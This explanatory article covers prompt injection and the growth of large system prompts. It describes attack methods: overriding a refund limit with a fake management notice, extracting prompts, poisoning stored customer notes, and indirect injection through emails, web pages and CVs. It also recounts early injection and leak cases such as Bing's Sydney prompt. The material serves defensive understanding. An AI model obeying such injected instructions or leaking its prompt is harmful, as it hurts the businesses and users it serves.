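# System prompt injection and the security of very large system prompts

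## What is a system prompt, and how can it be attacked?

A system prompt is text that the developer or provider of an AI product places before a conversation to set a language model's role, rules and tools. Users normally do not see it. A bank's chatbot and a coding assistant can run on the same model, and much of the difference between them comes from their system prompts. Developers write these prompts mostly in ordinary language, and some are now as long as a short book.

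Steering a model this way creates a security problem, because the model reads the developer's rules and everyone else's words as one run of text. Anyone who can add to that text can try to add rules. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when someone gets a model to follow instructions they have no authority to give. Whether a longer system prompt is easier to attack depends a good deal on how the prompt reaches the model.

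### From messages to one sequence

Before a language model can process text, software cuts the text into *tokens*, units of about four characters of English on average, and replaces each one with a number. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Everything to the right of the bar is the *context*, which is all the model reads for one reply. The formula has no separate slot for instructions, so x₁ may come from the developer and xₙ from a stranger, but both are entries in the same list.

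Developers rarely handle that list themselves. They supply messages, each with a *role* that records who is supposed to be speaking: the system, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or a tool. A small formatting program called a chat template then joins the messages into a single sequence and marks the boundaries with special tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used library of models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

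OpenAI (2025) published a full account of one such format, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models. Each message starts with token 200006, followed by a short header with the role, token 200008, the content, and token 200007, which ends the message. Harmony has five roles, which OpenAI ranks for cases where instructions conflict. From highest to lowest priority, they are system, developer, user, assistant, and tool. Harmony's "system" message mostly contains housekeeping details, such as the date and how much reasoning the model should do, while the text that most people call the system prompt is in the "developer" message. Both count as system prompt in the sense used above, since the developer or provider supplies them and they come before the conversation.

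The developer message also contains the *tool descriptions*, which state what each external function does and how to call it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a call to a weather function in a fixed format and stops. The application runs the function, puts the result in a new message with the function's name as its role, and adds that message to the end of the sequence. It then sends the rules, the tool descriptions, the question, the model's own reasoning, the call and the result through the model again. A model that acts through tools over several steps is called an *agent*, and each step can add text from a new author.

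### What a role label does

A role label is more like a strong hint about how the text should continue than a permission in an operating system. The markers have an effect only because the model learned from formatted conversations during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers for the user's turn. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the application leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

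An application can encode any reserved markers a user types as ordinary characters, which prevents the user from faking a boundary between messages. But a message can still contain instructions in plain words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models judge who is speaking partly by how a passage sounds.

SQL injection is a similar attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a vulnerable program pastes it into its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent: a model with one input for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such inputs, but attackers could still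 inject instructions through the data. By April 2023, Willison had come to think that separating the two would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

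Instead of a boundary, developers have an *instruction hierarchy*, an intended ranking in which system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text from tools and documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rulebook for its models, describes a version with more levels. OpenAI gives every instruction an authority level and instructs the model to put higher levels first. Users can still change much of the model's behaviour. For example, someone who asks the model to roast them can generally override the default policy against abuse, because that policy has less authority than the user's request. Changing the model's behaviour is therefore an attack only when the hierarchy gives the person no authority to make that change.

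### A shop's support assistant

Suppose a shop that sells camping gear puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt first describes the assistant's role as a polite support agent who deals with orders and products. A dozen policy rules follow, one of which allows refunds of up to $100 and requires a human to handle anything larger. The prompt then describes six tools that let the assistant look up an order, track a parcel, search the support inbox, send an email, issue a refund and update a note about the customer. The shop's developers wrote five of these descriptions, and the courier company supplied the one for the parcel tracker.

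The system prompt ends with the customer note, which the assistant wrote after an earlier chat. The application pastes the note in whenever that customer returns.

Today the customer asks for a refund on a tent with a torn seam and mentions having emailed some photos. The assistant calls the inbox search, and the application adds the email to the context. The model now reads all of this as one sequence:

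| Part of the context | Role label | Who wrote it | Entitled to instruct the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role description | System | The shop's developers | Yes |
| Twelve policy rules, with the $100 refund limit | System | The shop's developers | Yes |
| Five tool descriptions | System | The shop's developers | Yes |
| Parcel-tracker description | System | The courier company | Only on how to use the tracker |
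| Customer note | System | The model, from what the customer typed earlier | No |
| Chat message | User | The customer | Yes, within the shop's rules |
| Email | Tool | Whoever sent it | No |

*Trusted text* comes from a party entitled to instruct the model, while *untrusted text* is text that an attacker may have written. The role label doesn't reliably separate the two, as the table shows. The courier's description and the customer note both have the system label, although neither came from the shop. The label indicates where the application put a passage, and nothing in the token sequence records where the passage originally came from.

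### Override, extraction and poisoning

An *override* is a successful injection that makes the model act against its system prompt. For example, the customer might disguise part of a chat message as a notice from the shop's management that lifts the $100 refund limit, and the assistant then refunds $400. Lying about the torn seam could also cost the shop money, but that would be ordinary fraud, because the limit would still apply.

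*Extraction*, or a leak, means getting the model to disclose its system prompt or something stored in it. A customer who gets the assistant to recite its rules learns that refunds under $100 need no human approval, and could use that to commit fraud. The note may be more useful to an outsider, since it could contain a home address. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes most vendors' products as quite resilient to leaks, but still advises developers not to build defences that rely on secret knowledge.

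*System prompt poisoning* means getting attacker-written text into the system prompt, so that it affects every later conversation. The customer note is an obvious way in. If a customer claims a standing exemption from the refund limit and the assistant copies the claim into the note, the claim will appear under the system label each time that customer returns. A malicious sentence in the courier's tool description would reach far more people, because the application loads that description for every customer.

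Injections also differ in how they arrive. *Direct injection* arrives in the user's message, as with the false management notice. *Indirect injection* arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, a stranger could email the shop an instruction to send the customer's note to an outside address, with the customer's order number in the subject line so that the inbox search finds the email. This would harm the customer, who only asked an honest question. David C gives an example from recruitment, in which a candidate hides text in a CV that instructs the screening model to approve it for interview.

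An attacker can use either route for any of the attacks. For example, the stranger's email could also contain an instruction to exceed the refund limit, or a line intended for the customer note.

### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. A March 2024 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) distinguishes them by target. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it works because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection without that joining. If someone defeats the model's safety training to get napalm instructions from the camping shop's assistant, that is a jailbreak.

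The difference matters to anyone buying protection. Willison pointed out that a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch the napalm request but let through an email that instructs an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Forwarding figures is a normal task for an assistant, and this request is an attack only because of who is making it.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT did for image generation with DALL-E 3, and an attack that overrides those rules is also a jailbreak. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP's 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS database class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

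A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), instead distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by their disguise. It defines a jailbreak as presenting a malicious request as harmless, and an injection as presenting user input as a system-level instruction. This definition of injection fits the false management notice well but the stranger's email less well, since an instruction in an email may imitate the customer without pretending to come from the system. Willison's division by target is also more useful to the shop, which can redesign its own application but probably cannot retrain the model.

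### The first attacks, 2022 and 2023

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted a series of examples against GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Each prompt asked for a translation from English to French, but the text to be translated contained an instruction of its own. GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating the text, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Willison named the attack "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May as "command injection", and a Twitter user had used the phrase "prompt injection" the same month.

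Willison's post also showed GPT-3 leaking its own translation prompt, partly in Spanish. Within days, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, became a public target. Users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president and to disclose its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form.

That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) made these tricks a subject of research in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They built a framework, PromptInject, for composing attacks step by step, and studied two goals. Goal hijacking, a kind of override, replaces the application's task with the attacker's. Prompt leaking is extraction. Simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3, and they concluded that even attackers with little skill could do this. A later review, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language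 Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), identifies the model as text-davinci-002 and highlights their observation that models were highly sensitive to escape characters and delimiters, the punctuation that separates one part of a prompt from another.

The best-known early leak came in February 2023. The day after Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got it to write out its initial prompt, as Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* reported. The prompt gave the chatbot an internal alias, Sydney. Willison (2023) reproduced lines from the prompt, including a rule against disclosing that alias and another that described the rules as "confidential and permanent". A second student confirmed the leak with a different trick, posing as an OpenAI developer. This confirmation matters because a model can make up a plausible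 system prompt when pressed for one.

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption the same month in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Their targets included Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions on that page could steer the chatbot even if they were hidden from the user. They also listed other routes, including emails, code that a programming assistant imports, and text that a user copies from an attacker's website and pastes into a chat. An assistant that reads and sends email could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, like a computer worm.

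Greshake and colleagues also described how an injection could persist after the conversation in which it first appeared. Developers could give ChatGPT's plugins a memory that saved the current conversation, including retrieved documents. If one of those documents contained an injection, the memory would store it, and the attack would carry over into later sessions.

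## How large have system prompts become, and what fills them?

The Twitter bot that users hijacked in September 2022 had about one sentence of instructions, and the Bing Chat prompt that leaked the following February was a list of short rules. By June 2026, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude chatbot was about 120,000 characters long, or roughly 30,000 tokens. According to Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude at Anthropic, early models needed short prompts with many examples and prohibitions, prompts grew as models got better at understanding them, and now they are getting shorter again, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. The evidence that prompts are getting shorter comes mostly from one product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

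### Published and extracted prompts

Providers publish only a small part of this text. Willison wrote in April 2026, in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, with an archive going back to July 2024. xAI has also posted prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub, but when Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions missing from the published version.

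Anthropic's archive is incomplete too. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it contains one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Everything known about those comes from outsiders, who usually got the model to recite its instructions, and a recitation can contain mistakes. zep-us' *Claude System Prompt* compares its extractions with the published text and finds that the main behaviour rules are identical, but the product facts and the passage on recent events differ. Most of the extracted text has no official version to compare it with.

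In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) measured a copy of the prompt that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who collects leaked prompts, had extracted in May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. One figure for the size of its prompt comes from a forum post by saynchowdhury, *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, and the official text is in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 system prompts* (2026). The token counts below assume four characters per token.

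| Date | Product and model | Length | Tokens (approx.) | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ChatGPT, o4-mini | 15.1 kB | 3,800 | Extracted; Breunig |
| May 2025 | Claude app | 110 kB | 27,500 | Extracted; Breunig |
| January 2026 | Claude app, Sonnet 4.5 | 80,000 characters | 20,000 | Extracted; zep-us |
| January 2026 | Claude app, Opus 4.5 | 170,000 characters | 43,000 | Extracted; zep-us |
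| February 2026 | Claude app, Opus 4.6 | 162,000 characters | 40,000 | Extracted; zep-us |
| June 2026 | Claude app, Fable 5, core only | 22,000 characters | 5,500 | Published; Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude app, Fable 5, full prompt | 120 kB | 30,000 | Extracted; saynchowdhury |

These figures don't rise steadily. Claude's prompt was already very long in May 2025, and the Sonnet 4.5 prompt from eight months later was about a quarter shorter. On the day zep-us extracted the Sonnet 4.5 prompt, the Opus 4.5 prompt was twice as long, mainly because it covered browser automation. Account settings also affect the total, since the app lists the user's installed add-ons in the prompt.

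Much of the growth probably came before 2025. In *The Claude Artifacts system prompt (or message)* (September 2024), njpearman pieced together a prompt that included Artifacts, a feature for creating documents and small programs. It was already much longer than the prompts Anthropic published for plain chat.

AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) describes ever-growing length as the strongest trend across providers, although GPT-5.6's prompt was slightly shorter than its predecessor's. Grok and Alibaba's Qwen had minimal prompts. An unsigned cost guide, Token Pricing's *What real system prompts cost* (2026), lists prompt lengths of 9,847 tokens for the coding tool Cursor and 4,523 for ChatGPT with GPT-4o. It warns that Claude's tokenizer produces about 35% more tokens than the guide's counting method, so the Claude figures in the table may be too low.

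Reports of the Fable 5 leak give different sizes. AI World counted around 25,000 words, or about 70 pages. At the May 2025 prompt's average of 6.6 bytes per word, that would be about 165 kB, well over the 120 kB in the forum post, so the two copies probably don't include the same material. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) gives the length as 3,826 lines, but line count is a poor measure of a prompt's size because it depends on how the copyist formatted the text. The definition of a simple search tool can fit on one line or spread over more than a dozen, and Johnson has posted several differently formatted files of the same prompt.

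Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks*, an October 2026 index of Johnson's collection, lists prompts for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but doesn't give their lengths. There are no established lengths yet for the Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 prompts.

### Tools, rules and personal notes

Most of a large prompt is about tools. Breunig found that nearly 80% of Claude's May 2025 prompt dealt with how and when to use them. The largest component was the definitions of 14 tools. Some were very short, but the one for Google Drive search was over 1,700 words, nearly as long as the entire ChatGPT prompt for o4-mini. The 80% also included instructions on matters such as when to search and how to cite, so the tool definitions alone made up a smaller share.

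The share of tool descriptions is easier to measure in Claude Code, where they are separate from the other instructions. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 851 lines of tool descriptions and 169 lines of other instructions, so tools make up 83% of the total. For Fable 5, the published core accounts for about 18% of the prompt's 120,000 characters. The rest includes 22 tool definitions but also instructions on memory, so tool text makes up at most about 82%.

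The core is closer to what most people expect a system prompt to contain. Roughly 30% of it concerns users' wellbeing, with detailed rules on self-harm, eating disorders and psychiatric labels. About 20% covers refusals, and more than half of that is about child safety. Facts about Anthropic's products fill about a sixth, and tone and formatting about a tenth. The rest includes political even-handedness, how to respond to criticism and how to handle events after the model's training.

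Wellbeing and refusals therefore take up about 11,000 characters, or 9% of the full prompt. AI World used a language model to sort the paragraphs of leaked prompts by topic and found a similar share, with about 2,500 of the 25,000 words in Fable 5's prompt covering safety and wellbeing. GPT-5.6's prompt had roughly 300 words of safety text, which covered what its shopping feature may sell.

The app can also add notes about the individual user, like the camping shop's customer note, so two people using the same model may have different system prompts. Long instructions govern these notes. According to Sankrityayan, most of Fable 5's memory section is about avoiding misuse, including a rule to ignore commands in stored notes. Other rules list what the model should treat as sensitive. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Breunig compared the entry on financial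 details before and after an update and found that it grew from 14 words to 62, most of them clarifications and exceptions. For instance, the model may store a person's rent but not their salary.

### Why prompts grow

New tools are the most obvious reason system prompts grow, since each one needs a definition and often advice on when to use it. The full Claude Code prompt, including tool definitions, grew 28% between versions 2.1.2 and 2.1.34, to about 94,000 characters. zep-us attributes the increase mainly to functions for managing tasks and coordinating teams of agents.

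Developers also use the prompt to patch failures. In July 2025, Grok 4 gave embarrassing answers when people asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources on questions about Grok's identity, and later added the words "even when asked". OpenAI's April 2026 instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding agent, Codex, forbid mentioning goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

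Breunig calls such lines "hotfixes", after the quick repairs that programmers make to software already in use. Changing a sentence in a prompt is much quicker than retraining a model. Language models are known to miscount letters, so Claude's May 2025 prompt told it to number the letters in a word before saying how many there were. Fable 5.1's prompt has a rule against saying "honestly". Breunig suspects that Anthropic either found the habit hard to train out or heard about it too late.

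Some patches seem to respond to legal pressure rather than bugs. Fable 5.1 also came with a long new rule against reproducing song lyrics. News had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

Prompts also grow to cover events after a model's training. The May 2025 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president, which Claude could not have learned from training data that ended in October 2024. Willison (2026) quotes a much longer example from the Opus 5 prompt, which explains that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt also includes instructions for discussing the episode, including where to send people for more information.

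Safety rules in a system prompt can help even if they duplicate what the model learned in training. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1, which is from the same generation as Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that it responded better to such requests with claude.ai's system prompt, which contains safety instructions.

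Instructions added to patch a model's behavior can later be removed. When Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 with a new model in September 2025, the instructions outside the tool descriptions shrank from 188 lines to 169. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that training had made some of the old fixes unnecessary.

### Claude Code's 80 percent cut

Anthropic went much further the following summer. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Anthropic's Shihipar, reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The announcement does not report whether the shorter prompt makes the agent easier or harder to attack.

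Shihipar's explanation is that the old prompt constrained the new models too much. Anthropic had written strict rules to prevent earlier models' worst mistakes, even though the rules were wrong in some cases. One was that Claude should write no comments in code by default, which could conflict with what the user wanted. Under the replacement, Claude should match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. Examples had also become a hindrance because the models followed them too closely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly advises developers that a brief instruction can now steer most behaviours without a list of every case.

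Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. It put its instructions on code review and verification into "skills", files that the agent opens only when it needs them. It also moved advice on using tools from the main instructions into the tool descriptions. The agent now has to look up the full descriptions of some tools before using them.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu told Willison that each model now has its own system prompt and that only the most advanced models have the shortened one.

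Independent measurements broadly support this account. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* captured Claude Code's system prompts and counted the words. On Opus, the prompt fell from 2,686 words to 514 (an 81% cut) with the memory feature off, and to 830 (a 69% cut) with it on. Memory instructions therefore take up more than a third of the 830-word prompt. The smaller models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, still had prompts of 2,094 words.

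However, 2,686 words is about 18,000 characters, and zep-us had measured 94,000 in February with tool definitions included. The 80% figure therefore seems to leave out the tool descriptions. If those hadn't changed since February, removing about 2,200 words would have shortened the full text by around 15%. The actual reduction may be larger, since the agent no longer loads every description at the start, or smaller, since some instructions moved into the descriptions.

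The system prompt for Claude's chat app has had no comparable cut. In the update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic shortened a rule on how many searches to run from more than 110 words to 17, removing all the numbers. But the same update added the lyrics rule and the longer definition of financial details.

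## Do models obey a long list of rules?

A model can break its system prompt with no attacker involved, simply by missing one of the rules. Suppose it keeps each rule with probability p, and that missing one rule has no effect on the others. The probability that it keeps all N rules in one reply is then:

P(all N rules kept) = pᴺ

At p = 0.99, a model would keep all twelve of the camping shop's policy rules in about 89% of replies, but all 80 rules of a longer prompt in only about 45%. At p = 0.95, those figures would fall to 54% and under 2%. To keep all 80 rules in 95% of replies, a model would need p = 0.9994, which means breaking a rule about once in every 1,600 chances.

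N is the number of rules that apply to a given reply. In a real product, this is usually much smaller than the number of rules in the prompt. For example, none of the refund rules apply when a customer asks how much a tent weighs. Most experiments on rule count, however, make every rule apply at once.

### Where the formula breaks down

The value of p changes as the list gets longer, so the formula, which assumes a constant p, works only if p is measured with all the rules present. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models on 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten compatible rules that a program could check, such as including a keyword or keeping to a length. Multiplying the success rates for each rule on its own gave predictions for ten rules that were off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when the success rate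 for each rule was measured alongside the other nine.

A model's compliance with a single rule can drop drastically when other rules are added. In a coding test by the same team, Gemini 1.5 Pro respected a limit on line length 99% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance fell from 97% to 2%.

Independence holds up better, at least among rules that don't conflict. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 1 to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types, after removing combinations that no text could satisfy. With k rules in the prompt, the average success rate per rule closely followed this curve:

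p(k) = 0.720 × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule lowered the compliance rate for every rule by about 8%. Two rules failed together only slightly more often than chance would predict, with an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks both the rule that sets the number and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

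The formula also fails for averages across models. With eight rules, Vasileva's models kept each rule 41% of the time on average. The formula would then put the chance of keeping all eight below 0.1%, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Mixing strong and weak models probably explains most of the gap. For example, if one model keeps each of eight rules 80% of the time and another never keeps any, their average is 40%, but the strong model keeps all eight in 17% of its replies.

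### From 20 rules to 5,000

In an early test, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game from OpenAI's GPT Store and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules. Each rule required the model to include certain text under a certain condition, and the researchers sent messages that met the conditions. As the number of rules grew, pass rates fell towards zero for all five models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, even though the rules didn't conflict, the context was short and nobody was trying to trick the model. For comparison, the real prompts that the researchers collected averaged 5.1 rules that a judge could mark as kept or broken.

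*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on up to 500 rules, using a test called IFScale. Each model had to write a business report containing every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, and its score was the share of those words that appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the 500-word list, but it included only 68.9% of the words, down from 98.4% on a 100-word list. OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate for longer and then fell sharply, from 97.8% at 250 words to 62.8% at 500. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already down to 78% at 50 words. In most misses, the model left the word out entirely rather than using the wrong form of it.

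Those scores are now out of date. In May 2026, the software company Arize repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026). It first reproduced the old curves on three of the original models, then found that newer models included all 500 words. The newer models' scores differed on longer lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half of 2,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, leaving out 50.

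Two months later, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reported much worse results. Five models had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a word. Each cell in the table gives the share of 160 essays that followed every rule.

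| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 80 rules, four essays out of 800 were perfect. With 120 or 160, none were. The share of perfect essays would have fallen much more slowly if p, the chance of following each rule, had stayed constant. Sonnet 5's score on ten rules implies p = 0.994, which would make about 60% of essays perfect at 80 rules. The essay's fixed word-count range may also have made the rules harder to follow together, since each required word left less room for the rest.

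Much of the gap between this result and GPT-5.5 including 99% of 5,000 words comes from the scoring. Arize counted individual words, while Eliav counted only perfect essays, so an essay that followed 79 of 80 rules scored the same as one that followed none. Even a model that followed 99% of Eliav's rules would be expected to fail on more than half of the essays with 80 rules. The models and the rules also differed, and Eliav ran both Qwen models with reasoning turned off.

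Reasoning often helps models follow a long list of rules, but not always. In IFScale, o3 included 91.8% of 250 required words at medium reasoning effort and 97.8% at high effort. With 500 required words, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with reasoning than without it. Results for one model at one setting therefore don't transfer well to another product, even one that uses the same model.

Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. At 160 rules, two models followed more of them in the system prompt, two followed more in the user's message, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A rule's position in the list has no consistent effect either, so a developer can't protect an important rule just by putting it first. Models in IFScale tended to miss later rules, especially in lists of 150 to 200 rules. But *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that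 Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better on later rules, and when Vasileva shuffled the rules, position hardly mattered.

Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (October 2026) describes an experiment that tried to remove most of these complications. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replace one word with another, so all the rules are alike and none affects the rest. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, or 18 to 19 when every word needed replacing. At 95%, a text in which each of the 38 words to be replaced occurred once would be fully correct only about 14% of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these numbers don't show what current models can do. The method could be more useful than the result, because Kutomanov hopes to use it to measure how much load any given prompt places on a model.

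### How well word rules represent real ones

Researchers use rules about words because a program can check them reliably. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, it found that 66% of replies followed all ten rules they were given, while a program found that only 21% did. But a simple program can check few of the rules in a real system prompt. It can't check whether a reply follows Claude's rules on eating disorders, for example.

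Some rules are also much harder to follow than others, so the number of rules alone is a poor guide to how difficult a prompt is to obey. With a single rule in the prompt, the models Vasileva tested included a required word 98% of the time but wrote a sentence that correctly stated its own word count only 22% of the time. GPT-5.5, which did very well with lists of thousands of words, scores 75.9% on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark from the research institute Ai2. Leading Claude models score between 54% and 59%.

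*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models in conditions closer to real use. It paired the system prompts of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor, with realistic requests to make 707 test cases. The average case was 1,723 words long and contained 11.9 rules. No model followed more than 60% of the individual rules, and the best model followed every rule in only 27.2% of cases.

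Conditional rules, which apply only in certain situations, were harder than plain ones for every model. Success rates ranged from 24% to 42% on conditional rules and from 40% to 46% on rules about using tools. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o judged many of the replies, so these figures shouldn't be read as rates for today's agents. The low rates are still worrying for the camping shop, because its refund limit is both a conditional rule and a rule about a tool.

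*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) points to another gap between word tests and real prompts. It audited an agent that helped people reflect, in two studies that gave the same model different system prompts. Rules that anyone could check by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, changed the agent's behaviour, but an instruction to challenge participants did not. The participants also differed between the studies, so the prompts may not be the only cause of the differences. Still, the comparison suggests that following countable rules is weak evidence that a model will follow rules on manner or judgement.

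### Rules that contradict each other

A prompt with N rules has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of rules that could conflict. The shop's twelve rules form 66 pairs, and 80 rules would form 3,160. If two rules that apply to the same reply are incompatible, no model, however capable, can follow both.

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) deliberately left such conflicts in their test. They drew 1 to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22 and gave them to three models along with requests for advice. Their "follow rate" is the share of individual rules that a model kept, not the share of replies that kept them all. It was about 96% for each model with one rule, but with 20 rules it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

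Part of that fall was unavoidable because some rules contradicted each other. Fifteen of the 231 possible pairs were impossible to satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of 20 rules would contain about twelve of those pairs. A rule to reply in JSON, a strict data format, was incompatible with nine others. In one test with eight rules, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and so broke four of the other seven, with no error or warning.

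Some pairs of rules failed even though a reply could have satisfied both. For example, the model never followed both rules when one asked for exactly five bullet points and the other for a section on assumptions. Anand and Chattaraj put the share of such pairs at about 12%, slightly above their own confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. This is more interference than Vasileva found, perhaps because many of Anand and Chattaraj's rules dictate the layout of the whole reply.

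Real prompts contain contradictions too. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) looked for them in the prompts of three coding agents: Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines), OpenAI's Codex CLI (298) and Claude Code (1,490). Mason split the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one by its topic and by whether it required, forbade, advised or informed. Arbiter then compared blocks on the same topic to find cases where one required something that another forbade.

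This turned up 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt. Thirteen were rules repeated in slightly different words, which could become inconsistent if someone edited only one copy. Four were direct contradictions. The general instructions told the agent always to use its to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code changes and submitting them for review told it never to use that tool. A person would probably treat the narrower rule as an exception, and a model may do the same. Mason analysed only the text and didn't run the agents, so the number of contradictions doesn't measure how often the agents fail. The prompts date from February 2026, before Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's main instructions.

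For a less structured search, Mason gave all three prompts to a series of language models and asked them to note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings, but Mason acknowledged in an October 2026 correction that there was no record of a human verdict on any of them. At least one can easily be checked by reading the prompt. Gemini CLI's prompt required a sentence of explanation before every tool call, but limited replies to fewer than three lines and banned narration of tool use. On a task with several tool calls, the agent couldn't follow all three rules.

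Ordinary software often stops with an error when it receives incompatible commands, but a language model has no such step and keeps choosing the next token. When two rules conflict, its reply follows one and breaks the other, usually without saying so. The developer may never learn that the rules conflict, particularly if the model doesn't follow the same one each time.

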